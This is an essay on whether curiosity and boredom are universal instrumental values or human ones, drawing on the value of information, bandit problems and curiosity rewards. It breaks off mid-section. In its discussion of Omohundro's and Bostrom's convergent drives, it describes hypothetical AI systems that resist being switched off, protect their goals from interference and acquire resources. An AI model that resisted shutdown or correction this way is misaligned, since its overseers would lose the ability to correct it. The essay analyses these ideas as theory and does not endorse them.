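# Is Interestingness a Universal Instrumental Value or a Specifically Human One?

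## What it would mean for interestingness to be universal

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether every intelligent mind would find some things interesting and others dull, as people do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), held that the taste for steady novelty is a human terminal value, something humans want for its own sake and other minds may lack. A commenter replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value, useful to anything that has to search efficiently, whatever it is searching for.

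Interestingness might be universal because an agent that wants anything at all, in a world it does not fully know, usually does better if it first learns something about that world. But human curiosity also has a particular evolutionary history, so it may be specific to humans. Yudkowsky explains boredom, like the other emotions, as a habit that once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce and that people now indulge for its own sake. He wrote that evolved aliens might or might not have acquired roughly the same thing. He ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would take most of the expected value out of the future. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the belief that any AI would inevitably value novelty among the common arguments for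 rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### Ends, means, and means to almost anything

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it values as a means to something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and takes the car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the person no longer has a reason to drive, so the keys, which had only instrumental value, are no longer needed. Enjoying the taste of chocolate is plausibly a terminal value, since most people can't say what the enjoyment is for.

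A convergent instrumental value is a means that agents with very different terminal values would all have reason to pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gives the example of filing tax returns. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but a monk and a gambler both have reason to, because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of what they do want.

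People often confuse means with ends. Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that this is easy to do when the two nearly always occur together, and that a thought experiment can separate them. To find out whether someone values biodiversity in itself, he suggests imagining a rare rodent species of no consequence to anything else. The same test works for novelty. If a mind that already knew everything that could help it would still want to see something new, then novelty is one of its ends.

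Agents can differ in whether they value something as an end or as a means. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives often place some final value on their own survival, while an artificial agent might care about surviving only because it helps achieve its other goals. Similarly, humans could value novelty as an end while other minds value it as a means.

Some doubt that instrumental and terminal goals can be cleanly separated. The forum post *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused* compares values to genes. The genes for chlorophyll evolved first and later genes had to be compatible with them, so they look fixed, as though the rest of the plant's genes existed to pass them on. Early human values may seem fixed for a similar reason. If so, novelty could be an end in itself to a greater or lesser degree. We could still use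 the thought experiment to tell minds apart, though, because a mind that stops looking once it has what it needs behaves differently from one that carries on.

### From a chess robot to a list of shared goals

The argument that very different AI systems would share some goals took shape in 2007 and 2008, in papers and talks by Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving AI. He set out the steps in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and end up no better off. A system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies. Drawing on the economics of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Omohundro argued that its behaviour will approach that of an expected-utility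 maximiser, an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score by its own goals. Such an agent needs space, time, matter and usable energy, and more of these helps with almost any goal. Even a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it cannot win games once it is off.

Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", and his list changed over the years. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) there are four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted eight weeks later and published in 2008, argues that advanced systems will

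- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals and approximate rational economic behaviour
- protect those goals, and themselves, from interference
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Creativity is no longer listed. It is also missing from the list in Omohundro's *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), which consists of self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement.

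Creativity is the closest thing to a love of novelty on any of these lists. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro described it as a search for new subgoals that would raise the agent's utility. He thought it pushed "in a much more human direction" than the other drives, and that music, love and poetry could arise from it. But an agent could have this drive in full and still drop every new idea that did not raise its utility.

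Bostrom gave the argument its now standard form. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five:

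- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work for something else
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values
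- resource acquisition.

Bostrom's list includes neither curiosity nor novelty. The closest entry is cognitive enhancement, where he adds that agents will tend to "instrumentally value many kinds of information". He qualifies this because knowledge takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, permanently attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. His conclusion includes scientific curiosity among the final values that we should not assume a superintelligence would share. So the paper that people cite for convergence supports the claim that agents will tend to gather information, but not the claim that a love of discovery is universal.

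A convergence argument can only show that a kind of strategy serves many different goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, divides the set of all possible strategies in some simple way into a class X and the rest. Each goal has a best strategy, and X is a convergent instrumental strategy if, for most goals that have a short description, the best strategy is probably in X. Suppose X is "strategies that begin by finding things out". Even if the best strategy for nearly every goal were in X, the goals themselves need not mention finding things out. To conclude that agents value discovery in itself, we need a separate argument about how they come by their goals.

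Convergent goals are also not necessarily universal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives exceptions. An AI whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would not gather more of them, and if two AIs had the same goal, the weaker might destroy itself to let the stronger pursue it alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises the claim that power is a convergent goal and finds at least some truth in it, but perhaps little predictive use, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The same objection seems to apply to information. A chemical survey of a planet and a seismic one reveal different things, and which is worth more depends on what the surveyor is trying to do.

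### Four claims under one word

"Interestingness is universal" can mean any of the following.

1. Any capable agent gathers information.
2. Any capable agent avoids pointless repetition.
3. Any capable agent values novelty for its own sake.
4. Any capable agent finds interesting what humans find interesting.

An agent with a single practical goal can gather information and avoid pointless repetition. For example, the only goal of a probe orbiting an icy moon might be to find the best source of water ice for a crew that will land in three years. It has a radar, a camera and a limited supply of fuel. It would make a coarse map, then spend its fuel on the regions where its estimates are least certain and a good reading might change its recommendation. It would scan a crater twice only if noise in the first scan made another one worth the fuel.

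The camera passes over a ring of stones so regular that any geologist would want to stop. The ring has no bearing on ice, so the probe flies on. In the second year, it reaches the point where no further reading could plausibly change its answer. Half the moon is still unmapped and the probe has fuel left, but it parks in a stable orbit and waits for the crew. It has done its job well throughout without valuing novelty for its own sake or sharing human interests.

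Suppose the engineers had added an intrinsic reward, a bonus for learning anything new, to the probe's reward for finding ice. The probe would then keep exploring after it had found the ice. But a mind can love novelty without having anything like human tastes, so the probe might still pass over the ring of stones if it learned faster from the way dust grains scatter its radar.

Whether repetition is pointless depends on the agent's goal. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that only wants to make paperclips and, once further thought no longer helps, repeats the best method it knows over and over. A person would find that unbearable. But each repetition serves the machine's goal by making another paperclip, so the machine is not a counterexample to the claim about pointless repetition.

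### Criterion, verdict and feeling

"Finding the same things interesting" is also ambiguous, because two minds could share either a criterion of interest or a verdict of interest. A criterion is the rule by which a mind decides what is interesting. A verdict is what a mind finds interesting under that rule, given its knowledge and senses. Yudkowsky's criterion is roughly that an activity is novel if it teaches the agent an insight it did not already have. A schoolchild and a mathematician could both follow that rule and still disagree about whether a proof that there are infinitely many primes is interesting.

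The distinction helps with an objection from commenters on Yudkowsky's post. One asked whether his idea of boredom was the human one or merely his own, and another pointed to people who enjoy playing the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times. A later reply suggested that such players notice finer details and so find something new each time. If so, they share Yudkowsky's criterion and differ only in their verdicts. If they simply enjoy the repetition, then humans do not all share the same criterion.

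Yudkowsky imagines aliens whose criteria for interestingness differ from ours. Some would find a video game new after a slight change in the colour of its pixels, and could play one level for ever. Others have such a strict standard for what counts as new that after watching one day in one human's life they would never bother with the rest of us. He also imagines aliens whose criterion is close to ours. Their art would be unlike anything humans had seen, but humans could still recognise it as good. Sharing a criterion is a much weaker kind of universality than agreeing about particular works or topics, and it is easier to believe. It is also the kind a theorist needs to propose a single measure of interest for all minds. One such measure is compression progress, the number of bits an observer saves in describing its experience when it discovers a regularity.

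Boredom, finally, is both a feeling of restless dislike for what one is doing and the behaviour of leaving an activity that has stopped offering anything new. Either can occur without the other. A bored night watchman may stay at his post, and a search program skips the squares it has already checked, presumably without feeling anything. Yudkowsky and Soares divide human curiosity further, into the impulse to investigate, the enjoyment of investigating, and the approval people give to that enjoyment when they call knowledge worth having in itself. They think a mind could investigate without enjoying it or approving of the enjoyment.

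Some of the 2009 disagreement comes from this double meaning. The commenter defined boredom as a behavioural tendency to avoid repeatedly sampling the same region of a search space, whereas Yudkowsky meant an emotion and the value that humans have made of it. Both could be right about what they were describing.

### What could count as evidence

Only one technological civilisation is known, and everyone who studies it belongs to it. This sample is biased as well as small, because a species with no curiosity would be very unlikely to ask whether interestingness is universal. The one known case would therefore look curious even if curiosity were rare among intelligent minds.

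This matters less for the claims about information and repetition, because much of the evidence for them is mathematical. Without observing an alien, a theorist can specify an agent, its goal and its uncertainty, and work out whether gathering information before acting helps and when revisiting what the agent already knows is a waste. Whether real minds and situations fit the assumptions is still open, and the sea squirt is a reason for caution.

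Whether capable agents value novelty for its own sake depends on how they acquire their values, which is a question for observation and experiment. Evidence can come from animals of distant lineages and from artificial agents trained with and without an intrinsic reward. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues use simulated agents to study why humans are curious at all. A comment on the forum post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* lists conditions that curiosity needs in order to emerge and stay useful, including a memory, a life long enough to make learning worthwhile, and the ability to act on what one learns. The commenter notes that plants are never curious. The commenter also reports that many artificial agents learn surprisingly well with the crude method of acting at random a small fraction of the time. This counts against the idea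 that competence requires valuing novelty for its own sake, at least for agents that can pool experience across a whole population, as these can but a lone animal cannot.

The claim that other minds would share human interests is the hardest to test. Agreement among humans is weak evidence for it, because humans have a common ancestry. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but are close together in the space of possible minds. A machine with human tastes would also be weak evidence if it had got them from us. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and an AI that learned from human writing could pick up human interests in a similar way. A mind with a separate origin would be much better evidence. If such a mind were capable but indifferent to what fascinates humans,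 that would be enough to refute the claim.

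## Why almost any goal calls for exploration, and when exploration stops

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it acts than by acting without it. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of a race between two horses, A and B, which are equally likely to win. A winning bet gains $1 and a losing bet costs $2, so a bet on either horse loses 50 cents on average and the best choice is not to bet. But A has a three-quarters chance of winning if it rains, and B has a three-quarters chance if the sun shines. A bettor who first hears an accurate weather report can back the favoured horse and gain 25 cents on average, so the report is worth 25 cents.

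The general formula is:

> value of information = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected utility given that answer) − (best expected utility without an answer)

The average weights each answer by the probability that the agent gives it before asking.

Information has no value to an agent if it could not change the agent's decision. Suppose the weather mattered less, so that the favoured horse had only a 60 per cent chance. Backing it would still lose 20 cents on average (0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $2), so the bettor would stay out of the race whatever the report. The report would be evidence about which horse will win, but this bettor would have no use for it. Someone who risked only $1 would gain 20 cents on average from the same report. So the value of a fact depends on what the agent wants and what it can do.

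In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. On the theory he was criticising, a racehorse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given many further facts as well, and each is correct relative to its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him ten years later in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He proved that if an agent maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing never lowers its expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof step by step.

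The proof compares acting now with looking first. An agent that acts now has to pick one act and take it whatever the truth is. An agent that looks first can still take that act after every possible observation, and it switches only when the observation makes another act score higher. Averaged over all possible observations, looking first is therefore at least as good, and it is strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever the agent saw.

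Several people had reached similar results before Good. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a two-page proof by Frank Ramsey in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and the statistician L. J. Savage published his own in 1954. According to Torsell, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson also published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof works with any utilities, so it applies to an agent that wants money, paperclips or the happiness of others. This is the best mathematical support for the claim that any capable agent gathers information. But the theorem guarantees only that free information does no expected harm. An agent has a positive reason to look only if some observation might change what it does. Nearly any goal meets this condition in a world the agent does not fully know, though two agents may need to look at quite different things.

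### When free information does harm

Most information takes time, effort or money to get. Neth points out that nobody thinks you should read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or reflect at length before braking at a red light. An agent should stop gathering information when the next piece would not be worth the resources needed to get it.

Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, which in this setting means that its new probabilities will be its old ones conditional on what it has learned. Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this. People have strokes, for example, and even an agent that always updates correctly can have reason to doubt that it will. Suppose a charming stranger at the racetrack offers a tip. Listening would do no expected harm if the bettor could be sure of weighing the tip properly, but a bettor who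 might fall for a bad tip may be better off not listening. Neth thinks this kind of doubt can explain why people sometimes decline medical tests.

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* grants the assumption about updating and still finds cases where an agent should prefer ignorance. In one, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and puts $1 in that box. If you choose without any evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. But someone who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90 per cent confident it is right. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents. This happens because the note changes your choice, and the psychologist predicted the choice you would have made without it.

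In another of the post's examples, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, but only if she does not know who the villain is. A plot summary would spoil the novel, so she should refuse one even if it is free.

The theorem also holds only for some kinds of belief. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to agents whose evidence is uncertain. But an agent may have imprecise beliefs, meaning that it cannot put a single number on how likely something is. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to such agents, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Some philosophers treat results like this as a reason to reject rivals to the standard theory of choice, since refusing free evidence seems irrational. Neth replies that even the standard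 theory sometimes requires agents to refuse free evidence.

Most of these exceptions would affect a paperclip-making machine as much as a person, because they come from how an agent reasons or from someone else predicting its behaviour. The reader of the crime novel, however, refuses information she could easily get because she enjoys the suspense. An agent that valued discovery only for its results would not have this reason to stay ignorant, so the human taste for finding things out can sometimes make people want less information than such an agent would.

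### Two levers

An agent often has to try an option to find out how good it is, and while it does so, it gives up the reward it would have got from the best option it already knows. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Statisticians study it by imagining a row of levers, each with its own unknown reward.

Suppose there are two levers. One pays 0.6 on every pull. The other is untried, and it pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal chance. An agent with N pulls left that sticks to the known lever gets 0.6N. If it tries the new lever once, then half the time it finds a lever that pays 1 and collects N in total. The other half of the time it gets nothing on the first pull and goes back to the known lever, collecting 0.6(N − 1). The average is

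> 0.5 × N + 0.5 × 0.6(N − 1) = 0.8N − 0.3.

| Pulls left | Stay with the known lever | Try the new lever once, then use the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 79.7 |

The agent should explore if it has two or more pulls left, but not if it has only one, because it would have no chance to use what it learned. It should also explore as early as it can. Trying the new lever with ten pulls left gains 1.7 on average, but waiting until two are left gains only 0.1. Yudkowsky asks in *In Praise of Boredom* whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use a discovery. One commenter in their seventh decade reported that their tolerance for boredom had instead fallen, and that it had become harder to find anything new.

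One pull is enough to show which lever is better, so an agent has no reason to explore after that. With a thousand pulls left, it would use one to explore and the other 999 on the better lever. It would do this even if it cared only about its total payoff, and nothing it did afterwards would look like a taste for novelty.

Exploration can stay worthwhile indefinitely if the world keeps changing. Suppose the second lever resets every 20 pulls, so that it again has an equal chance of paying 1 or 0, and the agent knows when this happens. Making one exploratory pull after each reset earns an average of 15.7 over the 20 pulls, compared with 12 from pulling only the known lever.

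But faster change does not always mean more exploration. If the lever reset every thousand pulls, the agent would test it once after each reset, so one pull in a thousand would be exploratory. If it reset every two pulls, half would be. If it reset after every pull, the agent would never try it, because what it learned would be out of date by the next pull. An agent has as little reason to explore a world that changes too fast to learn from as one that never changes and that it already understands.

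### The Gittins index

Planning is much harder with many levers, because how much an agent gains by trying one depends on what it might later learn about all the others. In 1979 the statistician John Gittins published a rule that avoids this problem by giving each lever a score, now known as the Gittins index, that depends on that lever alone. The agent should always pull the lever with the highest score.

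A lever's score, or index, is the guaranteed payment per pull that would make the agent equally happy to take that payment forever or to start on the lever with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The rule assumes that the agent discounts later payoffs at a constant rate. If a payoff counts for 0.9 as much as the same payoff one pull earlier, then 1 on every pull forever is worth 10 in total, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10.

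The lever that always pays 0.6 has an index of 0.6. Call the index of the untried lever x. Half the time, the untried lever pays 1 for ever, which is worth 10. The other half of the time it pays nothing once, and the agent then takes x on every later pull, which is worth 9x. Taking the guaranteed payment from the start is worth 10x. So

> 10x = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9x,

which gives x ≈ 0.91. The untried lever pays only 0.5 on average, so its score includes a premium of about 0.41 for what the agent could learn by pulling it.

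The agent places this premium on an unfamiliar option only while there is something useful to learn from it. After a single pull, the agent knows whether the lever pays 1 or 0, so the lever's index becomes that value and the premium disappears. Before that pull, an observer might mistake the premium for a love of novelty, because the agent passes over an option with a better average to try one it knows less about.

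An agent that follows the index may also leave something unexplored forever. Suppose the untried lever has only a one in ten chance of paying 1. With the same discount, its index is about 0.53, which is below 0.6, so the agent never tries it, even though it might have paid more. A more patient agent, which values each payoff at 0.99 of the same payoff one pull earlier, gives the lever an index of about 0.92 and tries it at once. So two agents that want the same thing and believe the same facts can explore very different amounts because one cares more about the distant future.

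Gittins's rule is optimal only when the agent pulls one lever at a time, pulling one lever reveals nothing about the others, and a lever stays as it is while the agent isn't pulling it. Real research regularly breaks the second condition, because a discovery in one field often helps in another. The third condition fails when the world changes the levers between pulls.

### The paperclip maximiser and the cheesecake eater

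Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to treat the universe much as the agent treats the two levers. It would first put much of its resources into preparation, including research into better ways to make paperclips and harvest material from stars. It might not make any paperclips until after a long phase of harvesting. As research yielded less, it would spend less time thinking and more making paperclips. At every point it would repeat the best method it had found so far.

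Yudkowsky uses this example against one argument for universality, which is that any rational agent must trade off exploration against exploitation, and so will occasionally get bored with exploiting and go exploring. He accepts that the agent faces this trade-off, but he thinks human boredom is only one way of handling it, and not the most efficient. Humans want novelty at a steady rate, whereas the efficient approach is to explore a great deal early on and then less and less.

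Yudkowsky also writes that without a built-in preference for novelty, exploring will usually have less expected value than using the best policy already found. This is often true of a single step, since the untried lever yields 0.5 on average and the known one yields 0.6. But it is wrong early in a long life, when trying the new lever is worth more because what the agent learns can improve all its later pulls. An agent with no preference for novelty can therefore still have excellent reasons to explore, and Yudkowsky's own paperclip maximiser begins with a long phase of research.

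Yudkowsky and Soares give a larger example on the If Anyone Builds It website. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to consume cheesecake and values tastier cheesecakes more. It cannot calculate the perfect recipe in advance, as it perhaps could for something as simple as a titanium cube, so it has to make cheesecakes and taste them. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years trying every plausible kind, never the same kind twice, and use up one galaxy in the process. Once the expected gain from searching further became infinitesimal, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found and eat those until the end of time. They add that it would know a human would find this boring, but would not care.

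They also say that while such a mind was using up the first galaxy, it would have explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping it. For a million years the cheesecake eater would do more research than humans ever have, so it is not stupid or ignorant. It stops because more research could not give it anything it wants.

### The reply from unexhausted search

The commenter who called boredom a universal instrumental value, known in the thread as Tim, objected that the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search space. He argued that efficient optimisers do show boredom, in his behavioural sense, while most of their search space is still unexplored. He attributed the repetition in Yudkowsky's story to the particular example, not to efficient optimisers in general.

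Tim updated his comment in July 2011 to report that Yudkowsky had responded to roughly this point in a recording. Yudkowsky said that an ideal decision-maker does have a convergent solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but that it leads to a future humans would find boring and worthless. Tim complained that Yudkowsky gave hardly any argument for this, and suggested that Yudkowsky may have thought the paperclip example was enough.

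By this stage, they agreed that efficient search is a convergent instrumental value, but disagreed about what a world would look like if efficient search were anyone's only reason to do something new. Tim thought that humans already come close to valuing novelty purely instrumentally. He argued that human boredom is at least partly instrumental because it varies with the task, since most people do not get bored of food or sex. He also thought our civilisation would be badly flawed if we did not end up approximating the instrumental value.

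A commenter in a later discussion made a similar case. The commenter said that fruit flies and coast guards both search using Lévy flights, which combine many short moves with an occasional long jump to somewhere new. The commenter took this pattern to be mathematically optimal, and concluded that boredom approximates the best possible solution to the exploration problem and that a superintelligence would have a better approximation, and so a better form of boredom.

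This is a good argument that leaving a searched area can be efficient, but a much weaker one that the searcher would live an interesting life. A Lévy flight suits a searcher that has no map and is looking for scattered targets. A coast guard crew with a transmitter signal to follow would fly straight to the boat, and a crew without one would stop searching once it found the missing sailor. The pattern's efficiency during a search doesn't help us predict how long the search will last.

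### How much is there to find out?

The cheesecake eater uses only a billionth of its galaxies for research because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the gains from further research are infinitesimal after that. Even a tiny gain could justify more research, because it would apply to all the remaining galaxies. Using a second galaxy would be worthwhile if it improved the use of the rest by more than about one part in a billion.

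How much an agent should devote to research depends on how quickly the returns diminish. As a simple model, suppose that after the agent has used x galaxies for research, its best method falls short of perfection by a fraction 1/x. If it has a billion galaxies, it should use about 32,000 of them for research, or roughly 0.003 per cent. One galaxy would be the right amount only if using it for research brought the method to within about a billionth of perfection. Suppose instead that methods can improve without limit, and every doubling of research raises output by another 7 per cent. Then the agent should use about 9 per cent of its galaxies for research, or roughly 89 million.

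For paperclips, the first version seems closer to the truth. A paperclip of a given design needs a certain amount of metal, which limits how many an agent can make from a given amount of matter. But Tim had a point that getting near the limit might take a long time. In another thread he argued that expanding through the galaxy is useful for almost any goal, and that learning to do it well would take a very long time because of the scale of the experiments. If so, an agent might spend millions of years on research before it settled into a routine.

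That search would still be long, but it would end. In both versions of the model, the agent does its research first and then repeats itself, because a discovery is worth more when there are more resources left to use it on. Even when the agent spends 9 per cent of its resources on research, it spends the rest on repetition. The agent can stop once it expects to lose more than it gains by looking further, even if it isn't certain that it has found the best possible method.

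The commenter who raised Lévy flights suggested that filling the universe with paperclips might involve undecidable problems, which no single procedure can solve in every case, so the maximiser would always have interesting mathematics left to do. Another participant replied that the existence of a problem does not make it worth solving, and that an agent can often avoid the hard cases or work around them. The value of information supports this reply. Mathematics has infinitely many open questions, but a paperclip maximiser has a reason to answer one only if the answer might change how it makes paperclips.

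### Rivals and a changing world

A better hope for continued exploration is that the world will keep changing, as when the second lever resets. Other intelligent agents are the most likely cause, since each has a reason to find methods the others haven't prepared for. According to one forum argument, as long as competition continues, the environment will change quickly enough that minds have to keep learning, and therefore have to keep something like boredom.

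Competition does often have this effect, but there are two difficulties. The first is that competition may end. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has no rivals in his story, and an agent that had defeated its rivals, or agreed a permanent division of resources with them, would no longer have to learn in order to compete. The commenter who raised Lévy flights accepted that much depends on how common intelligent life is. An agent has to remain intelligent if other intelligent beings already hold most of the territory it could ever reach, but it may not have to if that territory is empty.

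The second is that competition does not always reward intelligence. In Core War and Tierra, two systems in which small computer programs compete for space in a computer's memory, the winner under tight resource limits is typically a very simple program that copies itself or attacks quickly. The participant who gave these examples argued that thinking uses a lot of resources, and that its benefits barely outweigh this except in a few niches. On this view, simulations in which agents grow cleverer under competition often work because thinking doesn't use up the agents' resources. If so, competition might fill a universe with very good replicators that find nothing interesting.

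The examples do not show that this will happen. Human intelligence arose under competition, and a civilisation that has already developed science may have the resources for a great deal of thought. But the examples show that competition keeps minds exploring only under particular conditions. The world has to be unpredictable enough that an agent needs to learn and stable enough that what it learns stays useful, and learning has to be worth the energy and time it takes.

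### Does endless research make for a varied life?

An agent that never stops exploring would keep learning, but it might not do anything that a human would recognise as varied. When the second lever resets every 20 pulls, the agent keeps testing that same lever forever. One pull in 20 is always exploratory, but the agent's behaviour is hardly more varied than if it never explored.

Tim argued for a more interesting outcome because simple goals can produce great complexity. His example was our civilisation, which he claimed maximises entropy, a measure of disorder. He found entropy hardly more interesting as a goal than paperclips, yet the process had produced space travel and machine intelligence. He compared this to Go, where simple rules lead to complicated play.

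Tim's main opponent in the thread answered that he had confused a side effect with a goal. People increase entropy, as cows increase the methane in the air, but neither is trying to. Humans have art, friendship and science because they want many different things, including novelty, and not because these all serve a single simple goal. Another participant doubted that maximum entropy production was an established law of nature. These objections seriously weaken Tim's example but not his general point, because a paperclip maximiser in its research phase would probably need very complex physics, engineering and computers, and a visitor might find it fascinating.

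The visitor might find it less fascinating as the research got closer to completion. Games provide some evidence here, because they are among the few activities in which players or machines can come close to perfection. In the later discussion that also covered Lévy flights, one participant described how variety tends to rise and then fall as play improves. Beginners have few coherent strategies, players of medium strength have many, and near-perfect players converge on a handful that nobody can beat. The same participant gave several examples:

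- When a Go professional crushes a weaker player, the final board tends to be a regular grid of stones.
- Databases of perfect chess endgames contain moves that win but that nobody can explain, except by checking every possibility.
- The fastest way to finish *Elden Ring*, a video game meant to take even skilled players many hours, involves running through a few doors and twitching on the spot, which exploits a fault in the game.

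Developers of competitive games have to keep changing the rules to stop play from settling down in this way. This participant noted that the universe has no developer to change its rules.

The evidence from chess and Go is suggestive but limited, because those games have fixed rules, whereas a civilisation can take up new activities. The other side in that discussion enjoyed watching record-breaking video game runs, and wondered whether perfect play would stay interesting in games too complex to have a simple best strategy. Humans have never come close to perfection in anything as open-ended as engineering, so nobody knows how much variety would be left if they did.

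An efficient explorer also varies only what might help it reach its goal. The cheesecake eater tries a different cheesecake every time for a million years, but most people would probably tire of them after a few hundred cheesecakes. Humans want new music and new friends as well as better cheesecake, and they often try something new without expecting it to be better than what they already have.

An agent could still live a varied life if its goals called for one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their cheesecake plan is optimal only if the agent's preferences do not already include a penalty for boredom. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that we might judge the value of having strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, rather than the value of eating one strawberry. An agent that valued whole sequences this way would keep changing its activities even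 after it had learned everything useful about each.

Having many goals would not be enough to keep an agent exploring indefinitely. Suppose an agent wanted both paperclips and cheesecakes and simply added up the two totals. It would make only whichever gave it more value per tonne of matter. If each additional paperclip mattered less than the one before, it would at some point switch to cheesecakes and end up making both. But it could then repeat a fixed mixture of the two forever. Once it had nothing useful left to learn, it would keep doing new things only if it wanted them for their own sake.

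## How novelty-seeking becomes an end in itself

An agent that could calculate the value of every piece of information would not need to value novelty for its own sake, because it could use the calculation to decide when to explore and when to stop. No animal can do this calculation, and computers can do it exactly only for small problems. Evolution or an engineer can instead give the agent a curiosity drive, which makes finding things out rewarding in itself, so the agent explores without having to know what the exploration is for.

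### Why the calculation is too hard

An agent choosing among ten levers, each of which either pays or doesn't on a given pull, could have any of about 5 × 10²¹ different records of wins and losses after a hundred pulls. A complete plan has to specify the next pull for each record. The Gittins index avoids most of this work, but not when the result of one option is evidence about others, as when finding one ripe berry bush makes it more likely that the next is ripe too.

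A curious agent relies on something it can measure immediately, such as how much its last observation surprised it or how quickly its predictions are improving. These measures are only a rough guide to what information is worth, so the agent will sometimes study things that never help it or ignore dull facts that would have. It may still be better off using them, because it has no way to follow a perfect guide.

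### A search for the best reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers usually take the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward evolution should build into an animal if all that counts in the end is the animal's fitness. Their definition is:

> best reward for agent A = the reward r that gives the highest average F(h)

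Here h is the agent's life history when it learns from r in an environment picked at random from those it might be born into. F gives each history a fitness score. The definition doesn't require r to resemble F.

Singh and colleagues' first simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 different rewards. Every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalized thirst, which made drinking an end in itself even though it added to fitness only by letting the animal eat. The most successful penalty for thirst was small, because larger ones made the animals drink so often that they didn't eat enough.

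The second experiment comes closer to curiosity. The grid now had two boxes, and the animal could eat only by opening a closed box and grabbing the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the animal's life and held food for the next 10,000. An animal rewarded only for eating could learn nothing useful in the first half, because no action led to food. The best of the 54,000 rewards that Singh and colleagues tried made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open. Animals with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could feed efficiently as soon as the food arrived.

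The animal goes on opening the same two boxes for thousands of steps, so it values opening boxes rather than novelty, although Singh and colleagues describe its behavior as play and exploration. Evolution could build in a liking for boxes because boxes matter in every environment the animal might be born into. If the useful objects differed between environments, a liking for any particular object would not help, but a reward for something more general, such as discovering what objects do, might help a great deal. The experiment shows that a means can become an end, but we need this argument about varying environments to conclude that novelty can.

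### Curiosity as a separate goal

Singh and colleagues judge every reward by its effect on fitness, so curiosity is worth having only if it increases fitness. In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) instead propose that animals explore purely in order to learn, and that exploration need not involve reward. On their view, an animal has two independent goals, to gather reward and to gather information, and pursues whichever currently offers more.

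In one model, the value of an observation is how much it changes an animal's memory. The animal compares its last reward with its last gain in information minus a threshold, interpreted as boredom. If the reward is at least as large as that difference, the animal keeps collecting reward, and otherwise it explores. The threshold stops it from pursuing ever smaller gains in information.

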